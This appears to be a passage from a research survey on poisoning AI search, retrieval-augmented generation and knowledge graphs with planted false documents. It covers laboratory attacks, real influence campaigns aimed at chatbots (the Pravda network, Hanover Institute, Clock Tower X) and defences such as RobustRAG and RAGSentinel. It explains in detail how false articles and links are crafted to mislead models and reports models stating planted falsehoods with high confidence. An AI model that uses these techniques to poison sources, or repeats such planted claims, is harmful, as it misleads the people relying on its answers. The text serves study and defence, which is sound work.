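Ou et al. argue that it is more realistic to assume attackers control the wording than the evidence, because few can tamper with the evidence behind a fact-checker that searches the open web. He et al. in effect counter that attackers don't need to tamper with anything. AVeriTeC's documents come from 397,491 sources, including sites where any user can post.

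Rewording a claim requires the least access, but the attacker loses control of the wording once a reader types the question in their own words. A claim full of indirect references and double negatives is also less likely to spread.

Planted evidence takes more work, but it affects everyone who checks the claim, however they phrase it. Fact2Fiction lost little of its success when the claim was a paraphrase. Its weak point is getting found. That is difficult on a subject that major news outlets cover and much easier for an invented scandal in a small town, so the realism of the attack depends more on the topic than on the attacker's technical skill. (Campaigns on the live web, which a later section covers, provide better evidence on this than laboratory tests.)

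The success rates of the two attacks on DEFAME are not comparable because they come from different sets of claims, and a Fact2Fiction attack counted as a success only if it reversed a verdict that DEFAME had first got right.

### One false article in first place

An attacker who reaches the top of the search results may need only one document. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four imaginary worlds with their own laws, companies and news, containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the worlds are imaginary, a model can't answer from memory. The researchers also removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching.

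Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions ten times each. They could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds. In the attack condition, every true article remained available, but the first search also returned one false article, written for that question, at the top of the list.

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
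| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition, so they reveal nothing about the attack.

The false article hardly changed how the models searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and article requests per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence also stayed high as their accuracy fell, much like that of the models that judged restyled articles.

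One question, set in a fictional world, was about the maximum fine under a law on AI agents. The correct answer, $2.5 million, appeared in at least four articles. A false article put the fine at $8.7 million, cited a study that doesn't exist in that world, and attributed the lower figure to an early draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and gave its figure with 90 per cent confidence. In some attempts, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

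This seems to conflict with experiments in which repetition swayed models more than the source's standing did. Here, the true figure was repeated, but the false one prevailed. One explanation is that repetition can't affect a model that stops reading after the first article. Another is that the false article included a warning that readers would see the lower figure elsewhere, along with a reason to dismiss it.

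Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat first place in the list as a sign of reliability, but they didn't test the same article lower down, or a true article in the same style at the top. The experiment therefore shows that one well-written false article at the top can be enough to mislead a model, but not how much of the effect comes from its position.

People using the same search tool did much better on a sample of 50 questions from one of the worlds, answering 98 per cent correctly with ordinary results and 93 per cent with the false article. This shows that the questions were answerable, but it exaggerates the gap between people and models. The participants answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered the right answer from the first time. They also knew that some articles might be plausible but false. The models were given a similar warning and told to be sceptical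 and compare sources, but this didn't protect them.

GPT-5, the newest model in the test, dates from 2025. More recent models may search more persistently or handle conflicting sources better, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current search agents would perform.

### False links in knowledge graphs

Some systems convert documents into a knowledge graph before anyone asks a question. The graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Mirai – launches – denial-of-service attack", where Mirai is a type of malware. The system answers questions by following these links, for example from the signs of an attack to the malware that causes them, and then to the recommended fix.

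A false link is more powerful than a false sentence because the system can combine it with true links to infer further claims. Suppose a health agency's knowledge graph records that the Millbrook plant supplies three schools and that under-chlorinated water can carry a certain parasite. If an invented story adds the link "Millbrook plant – supplied – under-chlorinated water", the system can infer that pupils at all three schools may have the parasite. That conclusion appears in no document, and anyone who traced the warning to its source would find two true facts beside the false one.

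Computer security is an obvious target because its knowledge graphs need fresh information about new threats, much of it from blogs, forums and social media. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) describes software designed to screen Reddit posts before a threat intelligence system uses them. The software scored each post on its content and on features such as its length, its age, the reputation of any site it linked to and the author's standing on Reddit. It classified 71.5 per cent of posts correctly in a test with equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts.

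Patient attackers can acquire most of those features, or take over an account that already has them. Khurana and colleagues mention that hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, after which the Dow Jones index fell 145 points in two minutes.

*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) showed that even a very small language model could write convincing false reports. The researchers trained GPT-2 on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports on hacking groups. One of the model's reports placed APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, in Moscow, but also included some accurate details. Professional threat hunters were as likely to believe the generated reports as the real ones. When the researchers fed the false reports into a security knowledge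 graph, the graph returned wrong answers.

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that, unlike those reports, targets a particular group of related questions. It uses a small number of false facts, chosen to push the system towards the attacker's answer to those questions without changing its answers to other questions. In the medical test, which used a graph of 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts, the aim was to make the system recommend throat lozenges whenever a question about treatment mentioned a sore throat, whatever the patient's other symptoms.

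Lozenges were among the system's top five suggestions for 10 per cent of these questions before the attack and 86 per cent with the planted facts. Reaching the study's headline figure of 97 per cent also required adding misleading evidence to the questions, such as an extra symptom. On diagnosis, planted facts alone raised how often the attacker's answer appeared from 2 to 37 per cent. In a security graph, they raised how often the attacker's chosen fix for a software flaw appeared from 4 to 59 per cent. A place in the top five does not necessarily change a decision, because a doctor or analyst could still pick another suggestion.

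The false facts had such a wide effect because a false link can affect questions that never use it directly. To cope with missing links, the software represents each entity by a list of numbers calculated from its connections, and it looks for answers whose numbers are close to those of the question. A false link changes the numbers for the entities around it. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 5 points, so someone monitoring overall accuracy might not notice the attack.

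The attacker in these tests needed a copy of 50 to 70 per cent of the graph, which is plausible if the graph draws on public databases but much less so if it is private. Xi and colleagues considered filtering out suspicious facts and training the system on manipulated questions, but found that making the system more resistant to the attack somewhat reduced its performance.

More recent work concerns GraphRAG, in which an LLM builds the graph from ordinary documents and then uses it to answer questions. *RAG Safety* (2025) notes that most earlier research on poisoned graphs measured how well software predicts missing links, which is little help in judging the answers a person would get from GraphRAG.

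GraphRAG offers some protection against ordinary planted text, which may not connect to anything already in the graph. *KEPo* (2026) describes an attack that gets around this protection by presenting a false fact as a later development of existing knowledge, so that it joins an established cluster of facts and ranks alongside them. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes two attacks that make small changes to the wording of source documents, so that the LLM extracts the wrong relations when it builds the graph. One targets a single question, and the other distorts the whole graph.

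*AuthRank* (2025), which proposes scoring the credibility of sources before an LLM relies on them, points out that fake threat intelligence could persuade security teams to misconfigure important services themselves. A false report can therefore do harm without any further attack. Each fact has to keep its source's score when it enters the graph. If the graph keeps only the link between Millbrook and under-chlorinated water, later users can't tell whether it came from a health department or from a website set up last week.

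## Real campaigns that reach AI systems

Laboratory researchers know which documents they planted and can rerun the test without them, but an investigator on the live web has to establish whether somebody planted misleading material, whether an AI system repeated it, and whether the purpose was to influence AI systems. Each needs separate evidence because chatbots may repeat propaganda written for human readers, and may never cite websites that a contractor built for them.

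### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in many languages. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) cites an estimate that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year, or about 8,000 a day. No person could read that much, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for software. They call the technique LLM grooming, which means publishing material so that language models absorb it in training or retrieve it when they search.

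A misleading page can reach a chatbot's answers through search or through training. With search, the page can affect an answer as soon as a search engine indexes it, and the answer often includes a link to the source. Training takes months, and developers may filter the page out first. If they don't, the model can repeat the page's claims without any link. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) treats this loss of sources as the worst outcome for journalists.

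One way to separate the two routes is to switch off web search. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), a project that asks chatbots the same question in several languages, did this for a question about Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election. In two of three rounds, Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. With search off, the error came from the model itself. The Russian answer was correct, though, so a difference between languages isn't in itself a sign of propaganda.

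The volume of articles is weak evidence of an intention to reach AI systems, because it could also help a site in ordinary search rankings. Better evidence comes from documents leaked in 2026 and published by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. According to Hovhannisyan and colleagues, the documents describe a plan by the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation, to create tens of thousands of clone websites and fill them with content. The Agency expected some of this material to reach language models and shape their answers.

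The strategy document is very direct evidence of the Social Design Agency's intentions, but it doesn't establish what the operators of the Pravda network intend. It also doesn't establish that anybody carried out the plan or that it worked, and an organisation that sells influence has a reason to make its plans sound powerful.

### Two audits that disagree

Published estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims differ widely. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for the news-rating company NewsGuard, found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the network 33 per cent of the time (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites (*LLMs Grooming or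 Data Voids?*, 2025).

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots refer to Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, which are subjects on which a chatbot can find hardly anything else. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have successfully manipulated the model.

The two explanations, propaganda volume and data voids, overlap because campaigns work best on subjects with little reliable coverage. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes propaganda that exploits these gaps. But the explanations lead to different remedies. If volume were changing what models learn, their answers should get worse even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well, and developers would need to clean their training data. If the problem is confined to voids, a few good articles on the neglected subject might be enough. Testing models on several subjects, with questions phrased in several ways, can help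 distinguish between the two explanations.

### Seven false stories in Armenia

In March 2026, videos on social media seemed to show the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. The fact-checking unit of CivilNet, an Armenian news organisation, found that somebody had altered genuine footage to make them. In a CivilNet test months later, Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally known artists had criticised Pashinyan. They asked each chatbot twice in each of Armenian, Russian and English, and 11 of the 24 answers were yes.

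This was one of seven narratives from campaigns before Armenia's parliamentary election in June. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question, a leading question with a false premise, and an instruction to write an article on the theme in a role such as a pro-Russian analyst. They gave each prompt to four chatbots twice in each of three languages, which produced 504 answers. Two language models scored each answer, and the fact-checkers reviewed the scores.

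The chatbots produced what CivilNet calls direct propaganda in 7.2 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 4.2 per cent of answers to leading questions and 53.3 per cent of answers to the role-playing instructions. The last figure measures how readily a chatbot writes propaganda on request. This is relevant to the mass production of false articles, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot has absorbed the story.

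The neutral questions are the better test of that, and their results varied widely by narrative. The chatbots got 12 of 168 neutral answers wrong. Eleven of those errors were among the 24 answers about the artists, a rate of 46 per cent. The other six narratives together had one error in 144 answers, a rate below 1 per cent. The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on which narratives the researchers included.

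This pattern fits the data-void explanation better than a general corruption of the models, although CivilNet did not measure how much reliable coverage each narrative had. Journalists rarely report that a rock star has not criticised a prime minister, so an invented story that one did may have little reliable coverage to contradict it.

It is less clear that the fake videos caused the wrong answers. Claude named Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. CivilNet does not list any of the three among the stars in the videos. Gemini may have picked up the general claim online and filled in the names, as CivilNet suspects. Or it may have guessed, without seeing the claim, that some famous Armenians had criticised their government. CivilNet found no such criticism by any of the three, but the question was so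 broad that one forgotten interview would make "yes" correct.

The researchers used the free versions of the chatbots because most people use those, so the results don't cover the strongest models. Across all three kinds of prompt, Gemini produced direct propaganda in 36 per cent of answers, Grok in 19.8, ChatGPT in 15.6 and Claude in 14.6. Claude gave 18 of the 25 refusals, and Grok never refused.

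### Questions chosen because nobody else had covered them

CivilNet came across what looks like a data void by accident, but the Global Disinformation Index searched for them deliberately for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The Index is a non-profit company that studies how websites profit from disinformation. Its researchers picked subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large questions about them. Both models could search the web.

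Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 per cent of them and Mistral in 71 per cent.

Those figures include answers that repeated a claim to cast doubt on it. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. The Global Disinformation Index says it had not. Claude replied, as a careful journalist might, that Russia's Defence Ministry had announced the capture, that every report it could find came from Russian state media quoting the ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral replied that Russia had taken the village, named the ministry as its source and added no caveat.

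Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent and Mistral in 20 per cent. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent. Multiplying these out gives the approximate shares of all 128 answers:

| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
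| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

Claude and Mistral scored the same on the headline measure, but Mistral presented a contested claim as fact about 1.7 times as often as Claude. Even Claude did so in one answer out of five, which is a serious failure because it could have responded that it found no independent source.

The models were also inconsistent. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers fell into four categories, from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent evidence of how a model handles voids in general. If every question was asked eight times, the 128 answers would cover only 16 questions, and the percentages would be much less certain than if they came from 128 independent answers.

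### What a sample of data voids can show

The study is good evidence of what these two models do when almost everything they can find comes from one interested party. That is the Millbrook situation, and it is the one an attacker would choose. It says little about how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. If $v$ is the share of users' questions that fall into a void, the overall rate is

$$r = v\,r_{\text{void}} + (1-v)\,r_{\text{other}},$$

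where $r_{\text{void}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the rates inside and outside voids. The study estimates only $r_{\text{void}}$. Suppose a model presents false claims as true in 20 per cent of answers inside voids and 1 per cent outside them. If 1 per cent of questions fall into voids, the overall rate is about 1.2 per cent, and if 10 per cent do, it is 2.9 per cent. The right value of $v$ probably varies a lot between users. Somebody who follows village-by-village news from the front will meet voids every day.

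The published results also don't compare these claims with true ones that only one side has reported. A small local newspaper is often the only source for a true story, so a model that never repeated a claim without a second source would be useless for local news. As in the experiments on invented evidence, the missing comparison makes the results ambiguous. Claude's caveats could reflect good judgement about Russian state media or a habit of hedging whenever sources are few.

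The sample also doesn't establish intention. In announcing the study, the Global Disinformation Index says that entities linked to the Russian state regularly use language models to amplify propaganda. The Volnoye answers are evidence that the defence ministry's announcement that it had captured the village reached the models, but not that it was aimed at them. A ministry at war has reason to announce a capture to human readers, whether or not it has considered chatbots.

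### Citing a source and believing it

Several investigations have counted links to Russian state media in chatbots' answers, which is easier than judging what the answers claim. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports on one by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. According to the Odessa Journal, about 18 per cent of the answers referred to state or pro-Kremlin media. The share was just over 10 per cent for neutral questions and about 25 per cent for malicious ones, and it was higher where reliable information was scarce.

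*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reports researchers' findings that Google's Gemini and other mainstream models had cited an outlet under European Union sanctions. In September, Reporters Without Borders reported that most chatbots give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The EU blocked two of those outlets, RT and Sputnik, in 2022. A chatbot that provides an RT article may undermine the sanctions even if it describes the article accurately, so the problem is partly about law enforcement and only partly about false beliefs.

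The language of a question affects which sources a model's search returns. In September's audits, Policy Genome found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. It notes that a page's presence in the search results doesn't prove that the model read it or relied on it.

In the data-void study, Claude read more Russian state-linked sites than Mistral did, including TASS and either RT or Sputnik, which the researchers never saw Mistral read. Ranking the models by the number of such sites they read would make Claude look worse, even though Mistral more often presented claims as fact. Counting links would also miss some sources. Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so the researchers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used.

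Set side by side, the audits turn out to have measured rather different things:

| Audit | Questions | Systems | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 10 AI tools | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims linked to Kremlin disinformation | 4 chatbots | Repeating disinformation | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Neutral to malicious | Several chatbots | Referring to state or pro-Kremlin media | 18% |
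| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | Seven narratives, neutral wording only | 4 free chatbots | Direct propaganda | 7% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims from data voids | 2 models | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the spread. NewsGuard's audit mixed neutral questions with leading ones and with requests to write misleading content. CivilNet's results suggest that this mix raises the rate, since its three kinds of prompt average about 22 per cent, three times the rate for neutral questions alone. The models also changed between 2025 and 2026, so the table doesn't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse.

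### Blocking known propaganda sites

The Global Disinformation Index proposes that chatbots' searches skip sites on an exclusion list, a regularly updated list of sites attributed to hostile states. The researchers tested a list of 191 sites on Claude, using 34 matched answers. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the exclusion list and for one with it.

The answers didn't improve. Ten of 34 agreed with the false or contested claim without the list, and 13 of 34 did with the list. The researchers rightly say the sample is too small to detect a difference. With 34 answers in each group, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 20 percentage points, so the test could have missed a large benefit or harm from the list.

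Hiding listed sites from search results would probably have a modest effect at best, because unlisted sites repeat what the listed ones publish. Claude's caveat about Volnoye depended on seeing that all the reports came from TASS and Sputnik. If a list had hidden those two, Claude might have found the claim on an unfamiliar news site and had no way to tell where it started. Labelling the sites in the search results would keep that information, but the model would still have to use it.

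A list also can't include a site until somebody has identified it, so the Millbrook sites would stay off it until after the story had caused harm. The same is true of newly invented research institutes, several of which appeared in 2026.

### A think tank with borrowed experts

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. The accounts had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a website dating from February 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the operation worked.

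The Burke Institute's site claimed to have world-famous experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. An article on migration by Kate Hooper and two co-authors came from the Migration Policy Institute. The Burke Institute attributed it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used her photograph. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports the use of real researchers' names.

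Most of the copied work was presumably sound, which made it useful to publish around the institute's own product, an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia and ran down Western countries. A checker that scored the site on the quality of a typical article would rate it highly. Other texts were clumsier, including one that referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated.

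The operators clearly planted deceptive material, but OpenAI doesn't claim that they meant to influence AI systems, and it reports no chatbot repeating the index. They used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and OpenAI says its models didn't write the site's articles. Most posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI says a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but it can't determine how they relate to the operators in Russia.

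OpenAI thinks what the operation built matters more than whom it reached, because the operators could have expanded it later. In October the company described two more cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One was a Russian operation with an invented "research platform", and the other was an Iranian operation that planted articles under the names of fake journalists. Human editors and search agents both tend to treat an institute as more credible than an anonymous blog, so a false front can mislead either.

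### The Hanover Institute

The evidence of intention is much stronger for the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Its website began publishing on 6 August 2026 and had more than 100 reports within about ten days, all related to Israel, Palestine or antisemitism. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) identifies the institute's creator as Piro, a New York company working for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, but a notice at the foot of Hanover's own pages confirms Piro's involvement and names its client. Piro (2026) also declared the arrangement in a US filing for agents of foreign governments, which lists the client as Havas Media Germany, acting for the advertising agency.

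404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports an April 2026 invoice for $900,000 and a later one for $100,000.

Many of the reports have titles that resemble questions to a chatbot, such as what caused the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. They are neutral in tone and have footnotes and tables of contents, but name no authors. The site says it omits bylines because institutional publishers commonly do, because a finding should stand on its sources, and because the subject attracts harassment. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 reports through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, and GPTZero classed 11 as AI-written with high confidence. 404 Media got the same result for three reports with another detector, Pangram. These results don't show whether the reports are accurate.

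Some of the content is fair, or at least inconvenient for the client. One report calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister has promoted that explanation. Other reports rely more on argument than on false statements. A report on starvation in Gaza discusses six documents from five organisations and argues that a seventh organisation would add nothing, since each one gathers material, applies its own threshold and publishes. But organisations that use the same procedure on evidence they gathered separately are still independent. An LLM judge with a rule about counting sources could easily mistake the report's argument for the principle that copies of one report count only once.

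Piro's website advertises "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and Hanover's site includes a file that makes it easier for language models to read. Together, these make it very likely that chatbots were an intended audience, though Piro's contract papers don't mention AI. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the work puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counters misinformation about Israel.

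Ordinary companies can buy the same service. In its advertising, Piro mentions brands that AI models describe poorly, and says it scores Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and customer reviews by how much they affect chatbots' answers. Most of this is legal marketing, and a firm with a good product might use it honestly. Fact-checkers will therefore often find pages tailored to AI systems, and the tailoring alone is poor evidence of deceit.

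### Whether the Israeli sites changed any answers

Another contractor for Israel, Clock Tower X, has been open about its purpose. Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's presidential campaign, runs the firm, which has a $46.5 million contract. The Quincy Institute's *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (2026) quotes his initial agreement, which promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

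Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign's strategists built nine websites, made a simulated AI platform and tested whether it drew on their pages. They concluded that AI platforms were most likely to pick up information based on solid sources.

It is therefore well documented that Clock Tower X planted material and intended it to influence chatbots. The evidence conflicts on whether chatbots repeat that material. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but gave no data. When Axios searched on ChatGPT, the answer cited none of the nine sites. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the paper's attempts to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites also failed. In July, however, the news site Drop Site published an analysis of chatbot queries and training data, and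 disinformation experts who reviewed it told Drop Site that the campaign was working. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, the analysis found that many chatbots, especially Copilot and Gemini, had trained on the sites. The Quincy Institute's page carries the same investigation, so it adds no independent evidence.

Even if a site's pages are in a model's training data, they may not have changed any of its answers. A model learns from an enormous amount of text about Israel, and nine websites are a tiny part of it.

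Results for Hanover are just as mixed. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing Hanover's articles in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. The questions were neutral, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026). A week later, Midlane's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) reported that his publication's tests had found no chatbot using the site, but noted that the Jerusalem Post had found Perplexity relying on it.

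These findings can all be correct. Chatbots give different answers to the same question, as Mistral did eight times about one village. If a site turns up in 5 per cent of answers, someone who asks 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it. A handful of results, whether failures or citations, is therefore weak evidence of how much effect a campaign has. A citation alone also doesn't show whether the answer would have been different without the site. To find out, a researcher could ask the same neutral questions many times with the site available and many times with it blocked, then compare the claims in the answers.

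Unlike the Burke Institute's pages, Hanover's carry a disclosure at the bottom that identifies who paid for them. Someone who reads only a chatbot's summary won't learn this unless the chatbot includes it, and Responsible Statecraft reports that chatbots frequently cite Parscale's sites without mentioning that they belong to an Israeli influence operation.

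## Defences across the whole system and their costs

Removing copies, looking for a post that directly supports a claim, guessing at deceptive intent and excluding known propaganda sites each deal with one kind of attack. A system that searches the open web will also face attacks that nobody has listed, so it needs defences that limit the effect of any false document. These defences can make the system miss correct answers and block legitimate tasks, and they may fail once an attacker has studied them.

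### Answering from each document separately

An LLM usually reads all the retrieved documents together, so one false document can change how it reads the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed keeping the documents apart. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an LLM answers from documents a search has just returned.) Their system, RobustRAG, handles short questions like this:

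1. The LLM answers the question once per document, seeing only that document, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
3. The software discards words that appear in too few answers.
4. The LLM writes a final answer from the remaining words, without seeing the documents again.

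For a multiple-choice question, a simple vote can replace steps 2 to 4, which makes the guarantee easy to follow. Suppose a search returns $k$ documents and an attacker can plant $k'$ of them. Among the $k - k'$ honest documents, $n_1$ support the leading answer and $n_2$ the runner-up. The attacker can't change the result if

$$n_1 - n_2 > k',$$

because even if every planted document voted for the runner-up, it would still lose. With ten documents, two of them planted, an honest vote of 6 to 2 is safe. An honest vote of 5 to 3 isn't, because two more votes would produce a tie.

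In the best case, every honest document gives the same answer and the condition becomes $k - k' > k'$, so the attacker has to plant at least half the documents to break the guarantee. With ten documents that means five, and RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy did fall to zero at five. The guarantee usually fails with fewer planted documents, because some honest documents disagree and others don't address the question. One planted page is enough in the Millbrook chlorine case, because no honest page mentions the subject.

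The keyword version has a similar weak point when there are few usable answers. By default, it keeps a word that appears in at least a fifth of the usable answers or in at least three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten usable answers, a word must appear in two, so a single planted document can't introduce a new word. With five or fewer, appearing in one is enough.

Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version with Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent news, with ten documents per question. Without an attack, the defended system answered 71 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for an undefended one. They proved that the answers to 38 per cent of the questions would stay correct whatever a single planted document contained. When they planted one false document, the attacker's answer appeared 15 per cent of the time, down from 80.

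RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the undefended system. It also wrote worse biographies, scoring 64.8 out of 100 against 78.4, because reducing documents to a list of keywords loses much of their content. An LLM that sees one document at a time also can't combine a pump's shutdown date from one page with a chlorine reading from another.

### Keeping the documents that agree

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) try to recover that lost information. Their system also answers from each document separately, but then uses a natural language inference model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one whose documents rank higher in the search results. The LLM then reads the documents in that group together.

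Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 66.6 per cent with no defence, 66.0 with ReliabilityRAG and 60.4 with RobustRAG on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. When a document with hidden instructions ranked first in the search results, the model scored 31.2 per cent with no defence, 59.6 with ReliabilityRAG and 57.6 with RobustRAG. On biographies, ReliabilityRAG lost less than one point without an attack. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for documents containing false statements.

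The proof covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the documents, provided the contradiction detector makes few enough errors and the number of documents is large. With a perfect detector, the limit rises to just under half. But planted documents can agree with each other too. In the tests, the system also removed documents that didn't answer the question. For Millbrook, this step would remove the honest maintenance notice, which doesn't mention chlorine, and leave four false articles that agree with each other. Preferring higher-ranked documents wouldn't help, because the false articles would probably rank first.

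*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for documents that have an unusual effect on a model's internal state. A separate language model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the software records the change each document makes to that model's internal state. It subtracts the change that all the documents share, finds the centre of what remains, and discards documents far from it. The centre is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, so a minority of extreme points can't move it very far.

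The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with one planted document among ten. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts. TrustRAG, an earlier defence, removes suspicious clusters of documents and uses the model's own knowledge to settle conflicts.

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy without attack | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy without attack | HotpotQA: attack success |
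|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 38% | 76% | 51% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 55% | 23% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 9% | 71% | 19% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 61% | 6% |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but it lost 7 points of ordinary accuracy on one set and 15 on the other. With Mistral-7B, it lost only 2 and 5 points. TrustRAG might be the better choice where attacks are rare.

Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the model's internal state that an attacker can't erase, but their proof assumes that planted documents are a minority and that each one lies far enough from every honest document. The method therefore detects disagreement with the majority and would also discard a true report that corrects a widespread mistake. When four or five of the ten documents were false, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

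Most of these tests use very few planted documents. RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel all report their main results with one planted document in ten, and *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a provable guarantee, uses one in eight by default. But Fact2Fiction's planted documents made up about two thirds of what one fact-checker retrieved, which is more than any majority rule can withstand.

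*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a filter that looks for suspiciously similar documents. It may miss an attack when a search returns only a few planted documents, because they form no clear pattern, and it may also remove honest documents that closely agree. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) reports that, among earlier defences, majority voting often fails when poisoning is heavy, while aggressive filtering can discard useful material when poisoning is light. An attacker who knows which defence a system uses can choose how many documents to plant to exploit its weakness.

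### What attack success rates leave out

A defence can stop some attacks and cause new errors elsewhere. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, therefore recorded four answers to every question: with and without planted documents, and with and without the defence. If $P$ is the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's answer and $J$ the share where it introduces that answer, the net benefit is

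$$N = P - J.$$

On 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3-8B, an adapted version of TrustRAG reduced the number of responses that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35 to 11, as counted by an LLM judge. A simple text search had shown no net benefit, with the attacker's answer removed from 20 responses and introduced into 20 others, because it counted any response that mentioned the answer, even to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong read those 40 responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions.

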